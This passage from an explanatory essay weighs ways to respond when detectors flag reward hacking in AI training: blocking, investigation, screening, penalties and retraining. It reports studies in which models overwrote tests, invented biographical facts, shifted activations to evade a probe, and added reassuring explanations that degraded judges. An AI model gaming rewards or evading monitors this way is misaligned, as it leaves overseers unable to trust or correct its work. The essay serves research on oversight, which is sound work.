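Blocking a flagged action also works only if doing nothing is safe. A factory owner who rejects a widget loses one widget, but if a robber is already in the vault, rejecting the plan that would stop him may lose the diamond. ARC notes that even temporarily shutting down a flagged system could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations. Someone therefore has to choose a fallback and judge that it is acceptable.

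Repeated attempts can also weaken the policy. Suppose each hack has a 10 percent chance of escaping the detector, and an agent responds to each block by trying another hack. If the chances are independent, the agent has a 65 percent chance of getting a hack through within ten tries. Developers could end the job at the first flag, but then a single false alarm would end an honest job.

### Investigating the output

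An investigation can clear honest outputs that were flagged, but a reviewer has to judge each flagged output. For a coding agent, a few facts may be enough, such as whether the agent changed the tests and whether the program works on other inputs.

Other cases require a judgement about what the task was for. In one of Wong and colleagues' environments, a model writes short biographies and earns points for accuracy, detail and quality. The researchers created a loophole by giving detail double weight, and the model responded by inventing facts. Its average detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while its accuracy score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

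But the equally weighted total, which the researchers used to measure performance, rose from 0.96 to 1.46. Their best penalty stopped the hallucination and left the total at 1.25. They classify the invented facts as reward hacking, and most readers of biographies would probably agree, but the total alone doesn't support that verdict. The researchers had to decide that extra detail doesn't make up for so many false facts, and they set numerical cut-offs for what counted as a hack.

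If a reviewer can't tell whether a flagged output is good, they may confirm that it was unusual and still not know whether to use it. Developers then have to block the output or accept the risk of using it.

### Discarding or penalising flagged attempts

During training, developers can act on flags automatically. *Steering RL Training* compared two ways to do this in its test-overwriting environment. Screening removes flagged attempts from the calculation that updates the model. A penalty keeps them but subtracts 3 points, which is the full reward for passing the tests.

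The researchers combined both responses with several monitors: the true labels, the same labels with 10 or 30 percent flipped, a probe trained on examples of hacking, and a language model judge. They ran each combination three times. They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model to exploit loopholes during training and drops that instruction afterwards. This needs no flags, but it gave only partial protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

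With the true labels, the final hacking rate was about 0 percent with penalties and 0.9 percent with screening. Both responses also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, screening harmed programming ability less. At the same monitor accuracy, the screened models' success rate was about 2.3 percentage points higher than the penalized models'.

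A likely reason is that a penalty applies to a whole answer. When the monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, the penalty discourages the good code in it. Screening only removes the example from training, but it also doesn't directly discourage hacking.

The size of the penalty matters as well. Every properly formatted answer earns 0.5 points, and one that passes earns another 3. If a monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, a hack earns on average

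0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An unflagged honest failure earns a reward of 0.5, so hacking can still earn more than an honest attempt on hard problems. With a penalty of 4 points, the average reward for a hack falls to −0.1. But an honest solution that the monitor wrongly flags then earns −0.5, less than an unflagged failure.

Wu and Tang found a similar trade-off when they subtracted a fixed penalty from the credit for attempts with a high shortcut score. As they increased the penalty, it affected more legitimate attempts and accuracy fell. Scaling down the credit worked better because it mainly affected hacks that had earned a high reward.

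Three runs per combination are too few to establish how reliable a response is. Wong and colleagues, who ran the earlier comparison, later extended training from 200 to 400 steps and ran each setup ten times. Hacking now emerged in four of the ten runs that used screening, even though the true labels removed every hack. Correct answers that replaced the tests didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in training and earned full reward, and the model could still learn to replace the tests.

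This result gives some support to flagging answers by the mechanism that produced them. A detector that flagged every replaced test function would also remove the correct answers that reinforced the habit. Someone who cares only about working programs would consider many of those flags false alarms, but they might be useful.

Penalties also did worse in the larger study when the monitors were realistic, and most runs with a penalty from a probe or a judge still ended in hacking. The new probe, unlike the earlier one, was trained on other kinds of deception. In *Countdown-Code*, stronger penalties reduced one model's hacking rate on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent, but all the interventions tested there required some access to the true reward or to information about whether the model had hacked.

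### How a penalty creates a second proxy

Let R be the original reward, let m be 1 for a flagged attempt and 0 for any other, and let λ be the size of the penalty. Training now optimises

R′ = R − λm.

A model can increase R′ by doing the job honestly or by finding a hack that passes the tests and avoids a flag. Because the detector is now part of the score, developers need some other standard to tell whether the model is gaming the new score.

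Wong and colleagues observed two kinds of evasion in runs penalised by a probe. The model first learned hacks that the probe already tended to miss. After hacking became common, the model's activations also changed in a way that lowered the probe's score for the same text. The model learned this from the penalty alone, without direct information about how the probe worked.

In training runs where a judge applied a penalty, hacked answers increasingly included reassuring material. An explanation followed the code in 29 percent of them, compared with 5 percent in unmonitored runs. Each kind of reassuring material was only weakly associated with the judge's mistakes. But in three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. Keeping a second judge in reserve may therefore not be enough to reveal that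 a model is evading the first.

Monitors made by adding random errors to the true labels, so that they were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time, did at least as well as realistic monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

None of these monitors compared outputs with a trusted set, but an anomaly detector that supplied a penalty would create the same incentive.

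Strong penalties can produce useless answers as well as hidden hacks. When Wong and colleagues set the maximum penalty at twice the reward for passing and scaled it to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed into incorrect answers. Some of these runs produced programs that did little more than print "Hello, world!". Weak penalties failed to stop the hacking. Screening with a probe avoided the change in activations, but hacks that the probe already missed could still get through.

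In another run, the model never hacked, but the probe initially flagged about 60 percent of its attempts. The flags almost disappeared as the model's activations gradually changed. A developer who watched only the flags might have concluded that a penalty had fixed a serious problem, or that the model had learned to hide its hacks.

Wong and colleagues recommend setting thresholds that catch most hacks, even if they cause many false alarms, and using screening when the monitor is a probe. That advice makes sense when losing an honest training example does little harm. It would be harder to accept in a deployed system where each false alarm stops someone's work.

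### Retraining on a flagged case

Xu told Filan that what happens after a flag is "a bit confusing", though his standard answer, like ARC's, is to retrain the system on the flagged case. Someone then has to supply a better output or a reliable way to score new attempts. A programmer who finds that an agent edited the tests can write a correct fix for the agent to learn from. If nobody knows what a good output would have been, developers can only penalize the model for what it did. If the flag was a false alarm, the penalty could remove a useful skill.

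Developers can also improve the detector by collecting anomalies as they arise and using them to catch similar ones later, as Johnston and colleagues describe. This suits failures that people can tolerate seeing more than once. Catching a dangerous failure the first time is harder. Johnston and colleagues conclude that current methods may be effective for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably require advances in both detection and evaluation.

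### Judging a few cases after the fact

Reviewing flags takes much less work than specifying in advance everything people value. Reviewers would have to read about 9,000 outputs at random to find 90 of the 100 cases of gaming, but with the detector they read 585. At 20 minutes per output, the detector reduces the reading time from 3,000 hours to 195.

The judgement is often easier too. A developer who never imagined that a program could replace its own tests would probably recognise the trick on seeing it, especially next to a legitimate solution. The reviewer only has to decide whether this difference matters for this job, and nobody has to list the trick as forbidden beforehand.

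This advantage is greatest when people can judge any one output with enough effort but can't put that effort into all of them. It doesn't extend to the ten cases the detector missed. If reviewers also checked 300 unflagged outputs at random, they would have only about a 28 percent chance of finding any of the ten. If nobody can follow a plan's consequences, reviewers can see that it works differently from the trusted plans but can't tell whether it is a trick or an improvement.
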